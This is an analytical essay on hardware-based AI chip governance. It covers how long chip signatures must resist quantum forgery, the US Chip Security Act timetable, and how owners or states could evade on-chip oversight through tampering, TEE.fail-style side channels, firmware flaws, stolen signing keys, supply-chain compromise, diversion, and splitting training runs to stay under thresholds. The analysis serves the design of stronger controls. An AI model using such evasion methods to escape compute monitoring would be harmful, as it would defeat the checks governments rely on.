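The timing premise depends on how long a mechanism has to work, because a 5 per cent yearly chance of a break adds up to much more over twenty years than over two. If designers finish a chip at the start of 2027, nine years is a reasonable planning figure: two before the first sale, two on the market and five in service. At that yearly rate, there is a 37 per cent chance that someone will be able to forge the chip's signatures while some of the chips are still running. The chance falls to 19 per cent if governments need the mechanism only until the end of 2030. But some forecasters expect the decisive period in AI to begin in 2027. If it is over by the end of 2028, a chip designed now will arrive too late to help, whatever signatures it uses.

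### Three governance windows

Some chip-based controls would matter mainly in a few years around the arrival of very capable AI, when a reckless training run could do the most harm and governments would have had the least time to prepare. Emergency measures suit this period best. Ansari describes one, a "Global Compute Pause Button" proposed by Ramiah and colleagues, which combines caps on operations with offline licences and chip registries. If such a pause gave governments time to build other safeguards, a licence forged ten years later would do little damage.

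Export controls need to work for longer. A rule that keeps a chip out of China is useful for as long as the chip is worth smuggling, which is roughly its service life. The same time horizon applies to the Chip Security Act, because its requirements would apply to individual exported chips.

International agreements could last longer still. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect an international body to start with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology and then work towards a permanent one. They think an improvised early version would probably become unacceptable as concern about possible attacks grew. Belfield's proposal includes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years and was extended indefinitely by its members in 1995.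 A chip agreement that lasted as long would span many generations of hardware.

A mechanism built to last for one period can easily end up being needed for another. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill would let the US Commerce Department keep records of where exported chips are, and that these records could later help verify a treaty. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect that, by the time governments want an international system, companies may already be using some of the technology for other AI governance purposes. They warn against relying on it, since commercial designs usually assume weaker attackers than a hostile state. A designer who plans only for the first use may therefore choose signatures that will have to stay secure for much longer than planned.

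### The timetable in Congress

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law by early December 2026, but had not yet passed. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it and two other chip export measures to the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, approved them on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

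Of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Eastland says the chip ban would last at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version that would make it permanent. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese firms' use of rented chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard.

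In June, the Michigan congressman Huizenga offered a version of the Chip Security Act with a detailed timetable (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The final text may differ, though Eastland's sources say the bills changed very little in the negotiations. Under Huizenga's version, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Within two years it would have to assess whether better mechanisms were needed, then repeat that assessment annually for three more years. After each assessment it would have up to two years to require the improvements.

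If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027. The first improved mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030, and the last until December 2033. A chip exported in December 2033 and used for five years would have to resist attacks until the end of 2038, and the central estimate gives a 46 per cent chance of a break by then.

At least the first mechanisms will probably run on existing chips. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or functions such as a kill switch. The early location checks would therefore use whatever boot code and keys the chips already have. Licensing of the kind Bill Foster plans to propose in 2027 would need a separate law, which may have a better chance in the new Congress because his party, the Democrats, will control both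 chambers. The best opportunity to address post-quantum signatures under the present bill is in the later assessments, which must examine how easily someone could tamper with or disable each mechanism and what it would cost to do so at scale.

### The case for a short, early window

The most aggressive AI forecasts leave almost no time for new hardware. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. The group changed its forecast after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast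 as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

If these forecasters are right, the critical years have nearly begun. Rehman, who has no legal background and campaigns for a pause in AI development, complains that some of the Chip Security Act's deadlines are longer than the time she thinks is left before very capable AI. The newer version of the bill allows a year for the basic requirement, up from 180 days in an earlier version.

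The concentration of chip manufacturing is another reason to act early. Ansari argues that hardware governance is practical while only a few firms can make advanced chips, and that this opportunity is narrowing. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the furthest from completion. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. On that estimate, if work began in January 2027, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

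This argument sets a deadline for putting mechanisms into chips, which is separate from how long the mechanisms must then work. A government could use its influence over a few manufacturers in 2028 and still depend on the resulting chips in 2035. If the argument is right, the first design adopted may be hard to improve later, when more suppliers have entered the market and some of them answer to other governments, so leaving post-quantum signatures for a second version would be risky. The Match Act might extend the opportunity, since its supporters hope that tighter limits on equipment will make it harder for China to develop competing AI chips.

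The development estimate also weakens the case for treating flexHEG or metered licensing as a measure for the next few years. If the chance of a break is 5 per cent a year, the chance of one before metering became widespread would be between 25 and 34 per cent. Designers would have to plan for that possibility even if governments needed metering for only a year after it was ready.

### The case for a longer window

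Other evidence points to later dates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messier. At OpenAI, the length of research task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the original AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations from METR's chart implied. As Naam acknowledges, the argument has a gap because Anthropic, whose pace prompted the November forecast, has not published comparable data.

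Wider groups also forecast later dates, although for different milestones. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community estimate in late July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Its 2022 survey had put that date at 2060. The Metaculus estimates and the 2023 survey predate METR's report on Anthropic, the survey by about three years.

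The forecasts also change much faster than chips do. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, had in three months moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates that were only slightly earlier. The leap to 2027 came three months later. These forecasters revise their dates in both directions as evidence arrives, which is sensible, but a chipmaker cannot revise boot code every quarter. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less than even odds. He argues, in advice that suits chip designers well, that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when events take longer.

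Even if dangerous AI arrives early, the window will not necessarily be short. Suppose one company builds a dangerous system in 2028. Other groups will learn to build similar systems, usually with fewer chips as algorithms improve. A government that used licensing to restrict such systems in 2028 would still have reason to restrict them in 2033, unless it had found another defence by then. Supporters of the short-window view must therefore expect both that dangerous AI will arrive early and that the need for control will pass quickly, either because better safeguards replace the chips' signatures or because things have gone so badly that signatures no longer matter.

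### From design freeze to retirement

The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a test for organisations that hold secrets. An organisation is already late if the years a secret must stay safe, plus the years needed to switch to new cryptography, exceed the years until a quantum computer can break the old cryptography. The test needs different terms for chip signatures, because a future forger gains nothing from a location check that took place years earlier. The risk comes from chips still in use after a quantum computer can break the cryptography behind their signatures.

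Let D be the time from design freeze to first sale, S the period during which the chip is on sale, and V the service life of each chip. Design freeze here means the point after which the designers no longer change the boot code and fixed circuits. If Z is the time from design freeze to the break date, some chips will be exposed if

D + S + V > Z.

If D is two years, S is two and V is five, a design frozen at the start of 2027 goes on sale at the start of 2029. The last chip leaves the factory at the end of 2030 and retires at the end of 2035, nine years after the freeze. A break in the middle of 2034 would leave chips sold at the end of 2030 exposed for about eighteen months, but those sold in the first half of 2029 would already have retired. A break in 2037 would expose none of the chips.

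These inputs are illustrative and will vary between companies. Chipmakers rarely publish the date on which they freeze their boot code, so two years for D is an assumption about a typical project. Two years on sale may be too short. The family of chips that includes Nvidia's H200 first reached customers in 2022, yet Lau and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, US officials had approved Chinese purchases of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in a programme centred on the H200. By then, Nvidia was two generations further on. Five years in service is close to the period over which large cloud companies usually depreciate servers, but a working chip can run for longer. Smuggled chips probably would, because their owners cannot easily buy replacements.

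Because nobody knows Z, the inequality can't give a yes or no answer. The previous section's yearly chances of a break give a probability instead. The table measures time from the start of 2027.

| Yearly chance of a break | Needed for four years, to end of 2030 | Needed for nine years, to end of 2035 | Average share of the chips' working life after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
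| 5% | 19% | 37% | 24% |
| 10% | 34% | 61% | 43% |

The nine-year figure overstates the risk because it fully counts a break in December 2035, by which time almost all of the chips would have been retired. The last column corrects for this by averaging over the possible break dates, assuming that sales are spread evenly over 2029 and 2030 and that each chip runs for five years. At the 5 per cent rate, about a quarter of the chips' total working time would come after forgery had become possible. This measure is better if damage builds up steadily for as long as chips are exposed, while the nine-year figure is better if a single successful evasion would defeat the policy.

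A longer sales period raises the risk of a break only modestly. If the design stayed on the market for four years instead of two, the last chip would retire after eleven years, and the chance of a break at the central rate would rise from 37 to 43 per cent. Whether the rate is 2 or 10 per cent makes a much bigger difference, so better information about the December discoveries would help a designer more than a more precise estimate of service life.

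If a break came during the first two years, before any chips reached customers, the manufacturer could still change the boot code, but doing so would delay the launch. Under commercial pressure, it might well sell the chip with a publicly known flaw instead. Under the central estimate, the chance of a break in this period is about 10 per cent.

### The dilution objection

A sceptic can accept these probabilities and still doubt that old chips would matter, because the world's stock of AI computing power is growing so quickly that any one generation soon becomes a small part of it. If the stock doubles every ten months, the chips that exist on a given date supply only 2^(−24/10), or 19 per cent, of all computing power two years later, and 4 per cent after four years. In the worked example, chips sold by the end of 2030 would supply 4 per cent by the end of 2034, so a break at that point might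 seem minor.

The result is sensitive to the growth rate. With a doubling time of seven months, the old chips' share would be 9 per cent after two years and under 1 per cent after four. With a doubling time of fifteen months, the shares would be 33 and 11 per cent. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, but that figure describes the largest individual training runs, and the world's total stock of chips may grow at a different pace.

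Dilution also starts later than the objection implies. The vulnerable share shrinks only after manufacturers stop selling vulnerable chips, and chipmakers often reuse a security block from one generation to the next. If the successor to the 2027 design used the same boot code and stayed on sale until the end of 2032, vulnerable chips would still supply 19 per cent of all computing power at the end of 2034, instead of 4 per cent. If a third generation also used the code and was on sale until the end of 2034, nearly the whole stock would be vulnerable. The objection therefore holds only if chipmakers have already made the newer chips quantum-ready before the break.

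A small share can also be a large number of chips. If old chips fall from 100 to 4 per cent of the stock because newer ones are added, they still do as much computing as before. Their smaller share helps a great deal if a government wants to keep a rival from overtaking it, because that depends on relative computing power. But a government that wants to stop anyone from training a model that could, for example, help to make a biological weapon has to consider the absolute amount of computing needed. Better algorithms will tend to reduce that amount over time, which makes an old cluster more dangerous as it ages.

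As a rough estimate, if a chip like the H200 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, the 2,400 chips in the smuggling case would take about four months to pass 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model to pose systemic risk. They would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. But 150,000 chips, the number that Lau and colleagues say US officials approved for the Chinese company Tencent, would reach 10²⁶ in 19 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. A state that owned such a cluster and could forge its usage reports could hide a training run of that size, even if newer chips elsewhere made up most of the world's supply.

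An attacker still has to gather the chips, because forged firmware is useful only to someone who controls the chip it runs on. Most old chips will belong to cloud companies with no wish to cheat. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power will probably escape any agreement, but they doubt this would prevent it from governing the most powerful models. Their plan also includes a registry of AI chips without flexHEG mechanisms, since many such chips will exist when an agreement begins. If attackers could forge firmware for a generation of chips, inspectors could add that generation to the registry and monitor it by other means. This would be slow and expensive for a large fleet, but manageable for a few known data centres.

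The objection is weakest where governance slows chip production. Ansari mentions a proposal to use electricity consumption to check that chip factories have shut. If production stopped, the existing chips would be the only ones available, and their owners would keep them running for as long as possible. A treaty that only capped production would have a similar but weaker effect. The designers of an agreement to restrain computing power should therefore not rely on rapid growth in computing power to make its flaws irrelevant.

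### When the mechanism and the break would overlap

For a particular chip, when the critical years end matters more than how long they last, because a break before they begin does as much harm as one in the middle. The table applies four possible end dates to a design frozen at the start of 2027.

| Critical years end | Forecast that would fit | State of the 2027 design | Chance of a break by then at 2%, 5% and 10% a year |
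|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, with a quick resolution | Not yet on sale | 4%, 10%, 19% |
| End of 2030 | The same arrival, with three more years of danger | On sale for two years | 8%, 19%, 34% |
| End of 2034 | General AI in late 2032, near the Metaculus estimate | Last chips have a year left | 15%, 34%, 57% |
| End of 2050 | General AI around 2047, as in the AI Impacts survey | Retired fifteen years earlier | 38%, 71%, 92% |

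In the first row, the timing premise fails for new hardware, and so does the case for building it. Governments would have to rely on chips already in data centres and whatever software they could add. In the last row, a break is likely before the critical years end, but the 2027 design is not in use during those years. Engineers in the 2040s can choose signatures for its successors with far more knowledge than anyone has now. Post-quantum signatures in a chip designed today therefore matter most if very capable AI becomes a pressing danger between about 2029 and 2035.

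Rapid growth in computing power strengthens the case in the second row. If the world's AI computing power keeps doubling every ten months and every new AI chip sold in 2029 and 2030 has the mechanism, those chips would supply about 81 per cent of that power by the end of 2030. A mechanism can therefore become important within two years of going on sale. A 19 per cent chance that its signatures fail by then is too high to dismiss, although the mechanism may well face worse dangers in those years.

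Fast AI progress could also bring the break forward, so the early rows may understate the risk. An AI system that matches the best researchers could look for weaknesses in RSA and elliptic curves, and perhaps help to design quantum computers. Zvi, in *AI #197*, reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the US government in December in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. Someone who takes the November forecast seriously should probably use the 10 per cent rate, or a higher one. That rate gives a 34 per cent chance of a break within four years, close to the 37 per cent that the central rate gives over nine. A short window therefore protects against a break much less than it first appears to.

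For controls that must last for the chips' service life, such as export rules, the timing premise holds reasonably well. The chance of a break is 37 per cent at the central rate and about one in six even at the 2 per cent rate. Those odds are high enough to justify asking what a break would add to an attacker's other options and what it would cost to prevent. They would not by themselves justify putting quantum resistance ahead of protection against an attack that is likely to succeed next year.

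An international agreement is a different case because it outlasts the chips it covers. At the central rate, the chance of a break within 25 years is 72 per cent, so its members should expect one. Some generation of chips will probably be in service when the break comes, and nobody can say in advance which one. A chip designed in 2027 need not resist forgery until 2051, since it will be out of service long before then. The members would need to require post-quantum signatures at least one full design, sales and service cycle before the break, or about nine years in the worked example. For a break in 2040, the year in which the central estimate reaches even odds, designers would have to freeze the last vulnerable design by 2031.

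## Tampering, side channels and supply-chain compromise

An owner who wants an AI chip to report false usage figures can tamper with the chip, exploit a flaw in its firmware or steal the key that signs the firmware, all before the break date. Researchers have already used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from up-to-date servers. The damage from such attacks depends largely on how many chips one success affects. An attacker has to repeat most physical attacks on every chip or server, but a stolen signing key or a secretly weakened design affects the whole fleet, just as a forged firmware signature would.

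### Why the owner is a difficult opponent

Chip security has mostly protected owners from other people, as when a phone's security chip keeps a thief from reading the owner's messages. In chip governance, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the users themselves could be the attackers. A remote hacker has to get in over a network without setting off alarms, whereas the owner has the chip for years, runs its operating system, controls the building and can ruin a dozen chips while practising an attack.

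O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale of three settings from an earlier study of chip security. In the mildest setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In covert settings, they spend heavily but still fear discovery. In open settings, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

Petrie and Aarne apply similar distinctions to flexHEG. A company evading domestic rules would probably share the secret with only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, one of the larger known deceptions of this type, involved dozens of employees. If the company faced random inspections, it might tamper with only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. A state secretly evading a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to tampering. A state that openly abandoned a treaty could assign thousands, and once they knew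 how to disable the mechanism on one chip, they could set up a production line for the rest.

The tools are also getting easier to obtain. According to O'Gara and colleagues, prices are falling for scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and for focused ion beams, which can alter them. Governments would find it hard to ban these instruments because chipmakers use similar ones to investigate manufacturing faults. But newer chips have smaller features and more layers of metal, which make a particular security circuit harder to find and reach.

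A successful attacker might reset a usage meter, disable the circuit that slows an unlicensed chip, or copy the device identity key. A copied key would let the owner sign false reports only for that chip. To hide a large training run, the owner would have to repeat the attack on much of the cluster.

### Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has opened it, but does not keep an attacker out. A tamper-responding enclosure detects the intrusion, for example through a fine mesh of conductors in its walls, and then erases the chip's keys or disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne think that tamper evidence is enough to verify what chips have been doing. It is not enough to stop a state from misusing its chips after leaving an agreement, since by then the state will probably have sent the inspectors home. To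 prevent that misuse, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the attacker gets through.

Inspectors can detect widespread tampering by examining a random sample of enclosures. If the owner of a very large cluster has tampered with a fraction f of its chips, and inspectors always recognise a tampered chip, the chance that they miss all the tampering after examining k chips at random is about (1 − f)ᵏ. With a tenth of the chips altered and 50 examined, that chance is 0.5 per cent, or 8 per cent if the seals reveal only half of all tampering. Small-scale tampering is harder to catch. With 1 per cent of the chips altered, inspectors who examine 50 would miss all the tampering 61 per cent of the time, and they would need to examine about 300 to bring that below 5 per cent. The inspections would find nothing if the owner used stolen keys or a firmware flaw instead, because every enclosure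 would be intact.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. When they wrote in 2025, four devices, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, held the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne find the cost of defeating each device hard to estimate. That cost matters because most cheats will buy an unprotected chip on the black market if doing so is cheaper than getting through an enclosure.

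AI chips are also hard to enclose securely. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so its enclosure has to let air, liquid or heat through without giving an attacker a way in.

Enclosures also complicate maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware faults. If technicians may never open an enclosure, a fault that is simple to repair can mean losing a whole chip, but if they may, a cheat can pass off tampering as maintenance. Petrie and Aarne suggest enclosing several chips together with a few spares, so that the group can keep working after some fail. At the extreme, the whole data centre could serve as the enclosure, with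 seals and round-the-clock cameras like those that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Cameras are also the most practical remedy if someone defeats an enclosure already in use, because the maker can strengthen only the next version.

### Side channels and induced faults

A side channel is information that a chip unintentionally leaks as it works, such as the time a calculation takes or the power it draws. An induced fault is an error that an attacker deliberately causes. Petrie and Aarne warn that a well-timed fault can make a chip accept firmware without a valid signature. A post-quantum signature would not prevent this, because the attacker skips the check instead of forging the signature. Designers often defend against such faults by repeating important checks and comparing the results.

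Much recent research concerns trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that are designed to keep data secret and run approved code even when someone else controls the rest of the machine. They can also sign attestations. Petrie and Aarne consider them a relatively quick way to verify training runs, but think they are probably not secure against sophisticated owners with unrestricted physical access.

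Attacks published in 2025 support that doubt. Two research groups defeated Intel's protections with devices fitted inside a server, in attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), both were specific to its third-generation server processors, which use an older type of memory. In October a third attack, TEE.fail, extended WireTap to newer machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported that its equipment cost under $1,000 and that the researchers had extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD servers, including, in some cases, secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker could also undermine Confidential Computing, Nvidia's version of this protection, and run AI workloads outside any trusted environment.

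According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), an attacker has to fit a device inside the server and take control of the core of its operating system, and the attack takes three minutes. These requirements would stop most outsiders, but the server's owner can meet both without breaking in.

The work would also be manageable for a whole cluster. Servers commonly have eight AI chips each, so the 2,400 smuggled chips CNAS describes would fill 300 servers. If fitting and removing the device took an hour per server on top of the three minutes, ten technicians working eight hours a day would finish in four days. The same team would need about eight months for the 150,000 chips US officials approved for Tencent. A state with hundreds of specialists could do it in a few weeks.

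This estimate applies only to mechanisms that rely on the server's main processor, which is where the stolen keys came from. If a mechanism's key never leaves the AI chip, the owner needs a different attack. The published fault attacks on Nvidia hardware mostly concern graphics cards for desktops and workstations. In *GPUBreach* (2026), researchers used induced faults to steal another program's private ML-KEM keys from a graphics card's memory. ML-KEM is a post-quantum algorithm, but it offers no protection once someone has copied the private key. Related attacks gave researchers full control of the host computer, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Data-centre chips use different memory, so these results may not apply to them.

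A mechanism can also fail if an owner restores an earlier version of its records. *Hello Again* (November 2026) describes using a custom circuit board on a laptop to get around AMD's and Intel's protection against restoring old stored data. Offline licensing needs similar protection, because an owner who restored the chip's earlier records could use the same genuine licence twice.

### What manufacturers promise

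Manufacturers do not claim to stop most of these physical attacks. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans to mitigate TEE.fail, because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Intel took the same position, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's Confidential Computing did not claim to resist sophisticated physical tampering either.

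Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for the usual customer, who rents a server in a guarded building and worries about hackers or other tenants. Research on AI oversight has the same limit. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for proving facts about AI models that run on H100 chips, also excludes physical attacks, including swapping the chips. Manufacturers can choose to do more. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released firmware mitigations in December 2025 for a different attack that required physical access, even though it considered that attack out of scope too.

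TEE.fail is harder to repair. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a proper fix requires changes to the processor's memory-encryption hardware, and considers waiting for them unrealistic. In the meantime, he proposes that the organisation running a server sign a certificate for that particular processor. A customer could then confirm that the machine belongs to, for example, a cloud company with guarded buildings. The extra check takes about five milliseconds, and the organisation can revoke the certificate if someone compromises the machine.

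For chip governance, the value of this certificate depends on who is under suspicion. If an American cloud company rents chips to a foreign laboratory, the laboratory has no physical access to them, so the company's certificate is good evidence that nobody has attached anything to the server. But if the suspect runs the data centre, its own certificate proves very little. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines.

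### Flaws in firmware

An owner can exploit a firmware flaw without opening the server. Manufacturers regularly find and repair such flaws. Some require administrator access, which the owner of a chip already has. For example, AMD disclosed that a faulty signature check could let an administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. In May, AMD (2026) listed more flaws, including one that could let an administrator run their own code on the security processor.

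Petrie and Aarne think a company evading domestic rules might look for firmware flaws, or pay for information about them, because they offer plausible deniability. The same flaw can also be used against many chips. Even if each has its own device key, a program that extracts the key from one chip will usually work on others of the same design. After paying to find the flaw, an owner can attack 10,000 chips for little more than the cost of attacking ten.

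The usual repair for a flaw is an update, and a regulator can refuse reports from chips that have not installed it. For example, AMD's attestation report shows whether a machine has its microcode fix. This method fails if the flaw exposes the secret that makes the reports trustworthy. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract that secret from AMD's Milan generation of server processors, and could then forge a valid report for any firmware version. A machine running old firmware could therefore appear to have the fix.

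AMD did not think any action was necessary, because the attack began with a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes that first step as a legacy attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. This is reasonable for a customer whose server actually runs the new firmware. A regulator who distrusts the server's owner cannot rely on it, because the owner can forge a report showing the new version.

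AI systems that are good at finding vulnerabilities will probably make firmware flaws easier to exploit. They may also shorten the time between the release of a fix and a working attack on unpatched machines. AMD released its fix for the Milan flaw in 2021, but Shen and Qin did not report their exploit until January 2026. An AI system that could work out a flaw from a brief security notice might develop an exploit much faster, when many owners would still be running the old firmware.

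Defenders can use the same systems, and manufacturers have the advantage of access to the source code. For updatable firmware, defenders may roughly keep pace with attackers. Fixed boot code is harder to defend because the manufacturer can search it for flaws only before the design freeze. If the design freezes at the start of 2027, the manufacturer would have to find every serious flaw with the best tools available in 2026, while an attacker could examine the same code with the tools of 2035. Short, simple boot code is the best protection. Petrie and Aarne want a small security processor whose design outsiders can inspect, and O'Gara and colleagues recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that code behaves as specified, for the most critical parts. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia appears to have already formally verified some of the security logic on its chips.

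### Supply-chain compromise

Supply-chain attacks happen before a chip reaches its declared user. An attacker can alter the chip's design or parts, steal a signing key, or divert the chip.

Altering the design is the most ambitious of these, because the weakness ends up in every chip. The best-known precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. American and West German intelligence agencies secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged some of its machines so they could read customers' messages. The arrangement became public only in 2020.

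There is no publicly confirmed case of a government weakening an AI chip in this way, but a treaty could create the opportunity. Petrie and Aarne point out that states subject to verification may also help design and manufacture the mechanism. Such a state could add a subtle weakness to exploit later, or a hidden switch for sabotaging its rivals' chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the growing complexity of chips makes such additions harder to find.

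Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the security processor and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result, so that one corrupt supplier could not decide the outcome.

An attacker can alter soundly designed hardware during manufacture or delivery. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and made public in 2014 described NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing surveillance implants and sending it on. Such an operation affects one shipment at a time, and a careful inspector could find the alteration. Mechanisms that technicians add to finished chips are more exposed to this kind of tampering than circuits on the chip itself, because the extra component is shipped separately from factory to data centre.

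Stealing a signing key is the closest equivalent to breaking one with a quantum computer. In 2023 a ransomware group published private firmware signing keys stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, along with keys for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks firmware as a computer starts. The processors in the affected computers held a permanent fingerprint of the matching public key, so MSI could not simply replace the key.

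Someone who stole an AI chip's firmware signing key could sign firmware that the chip would accept, just as an attacker could by forging the signature with a quantum computer, and nothing in the signature would reveal the theft. Post-quantum algorithms do not help, because a thief can copy an ML-DSA key as easily as an RSA key. The remedy is to revoke the stolen key and issue another, but this works only if the chip's boot code can accept a new key.

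Manufacturers can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the key on a guarded machine or by requiring several people to approve each release. Suppose five organisations have separate keys and the chip requires signatures from any three. If a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three is about one in 100,000. In practice the organisations may use the same software or supplier, which would make the real risk higher. Even so, splitting authority protects much better against theft than against a quantum computer, which would need only nine days to break three 2,048-bit RSA keys at Farkas's figure of three days each.

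Diversion doesn't require an attack on the chip. The 2,400 chips that passed through a Malaysian shell company still worked as Nvidia had designed them, so a location check would have been useful. Petrie and Aarne warn of a different risk with flexHEG. Someone could take unfinished chips from the supply chain before the Guarantee Processor is added, and those chips would have no mechanism to defeat. Building the processor into the same piece of silicon as the AI chip would make this much harder. Otherwise, factories and inspectors would have to count components carefully to detect any that went missing.

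### The attacks compared

The table separates side channels and faults that require hardware access from those that software can exploit. Entries for an attack's cost and the traces it leaves are judgements where no documented case provides that information.

| Attack | Access and budget | What it yields | Chips affected by one success | Traces | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tampering | The chip, specialists and laboratory instruments; cost per chip unknown | A copied device key, a false meter reading or a disabled limit | One, or all those in a shared enclosure | A damaged enclosure, unless the attacker defeats it | Replace the chip; add seals and cameras |
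| Side channels and faults, with hardware access | The server and its operating system; under $1,000 of equipment for TEE.fail | Attestation keys or unapproved firmware | Those in one server | Few once the attacker removes the equipment | New hardware; guarded sites until then |
| Side channels and faults, by software | Permission to run programs on the machine; research skill | Other users' keys or control of the host | Those in one machine | Perhaps system logs, which an owner can delete | Software changes in some cases, new hardware in others |
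| Firmware flaw | Usually administrator access; mostly the cost of finding the flaw | False reports or control of the security processor | One at a time, but cheaply repeated across the design | Few | An update, unless the flaw is in fixed boot code |
| Altered design | Influence over the designers; probably a state's resources | A hidden weakness or a means of sabotage | Every chip of that design | Present in every chip but hard to find | A new design |
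| Altered parts | Access to a factory or a delivery | A hidden weakness or a means of sabotage | One batch or shipment | A physical difference from genuine parts | Replace the parts |
| Stolen firmware signing key | The signer's computers or staff; cost varies widely | The power to approve any firmware | Every chip that trusts the key | None in the signature; perhaps some at the signer | A new key, if the boot code can accept one |
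| Diverted chips | A shell company and the price of the chips | Computing power in the wrong hands | One shipment | Chips missing at inspection or silent when pinged | Seizure, or disabling the chips if the mechanism allows it |

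## Whether the more immediate threats should come first

Protection against tampering should usually get more of a chip designer's security budget than quantum resistance, because owners can already tamper with chips and nobody is known to be able to forge the chips' signatures. Preventing forgery also achieves little until the other defences are strong. It matters most when a state has to deceive inspectors about a very large number of chips. But designers have to do some of the work on quantum resistance before manufacture, even if the threat arrives years later.

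### The weakest-link argument

The argument for dealing with present threats first is that an attacker will take the cheapest route that works. Tampering works now, with equipment that costs under $1,000 in the case of TEE.fail, while no quantum computer that can forge a signature is for sale. An attacker who could not forge signatures would tamper instead, so protecting signatures against quantum computers would not stop attacks until tampering becomes hard.

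Petrie and Aarne consider a mechanism secure enough if getting around it costs most people more than they would gain. An attacker who could get around it by either tampering or forgery only has to pay for the cheaper one. If tampering costs $100,000, it makes no difference whether forgery costs $20 million or is impossible.

Some easy ways to evade oversight do not involve attacking the chip, and no signature algorithm would stop them. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, by splitting it into 58 runs of 10²². Petrie and Aarne mention that owners might secretly connect two clusters they had declared as separate, or exploit vague wording in the rules.

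### The reply from scale

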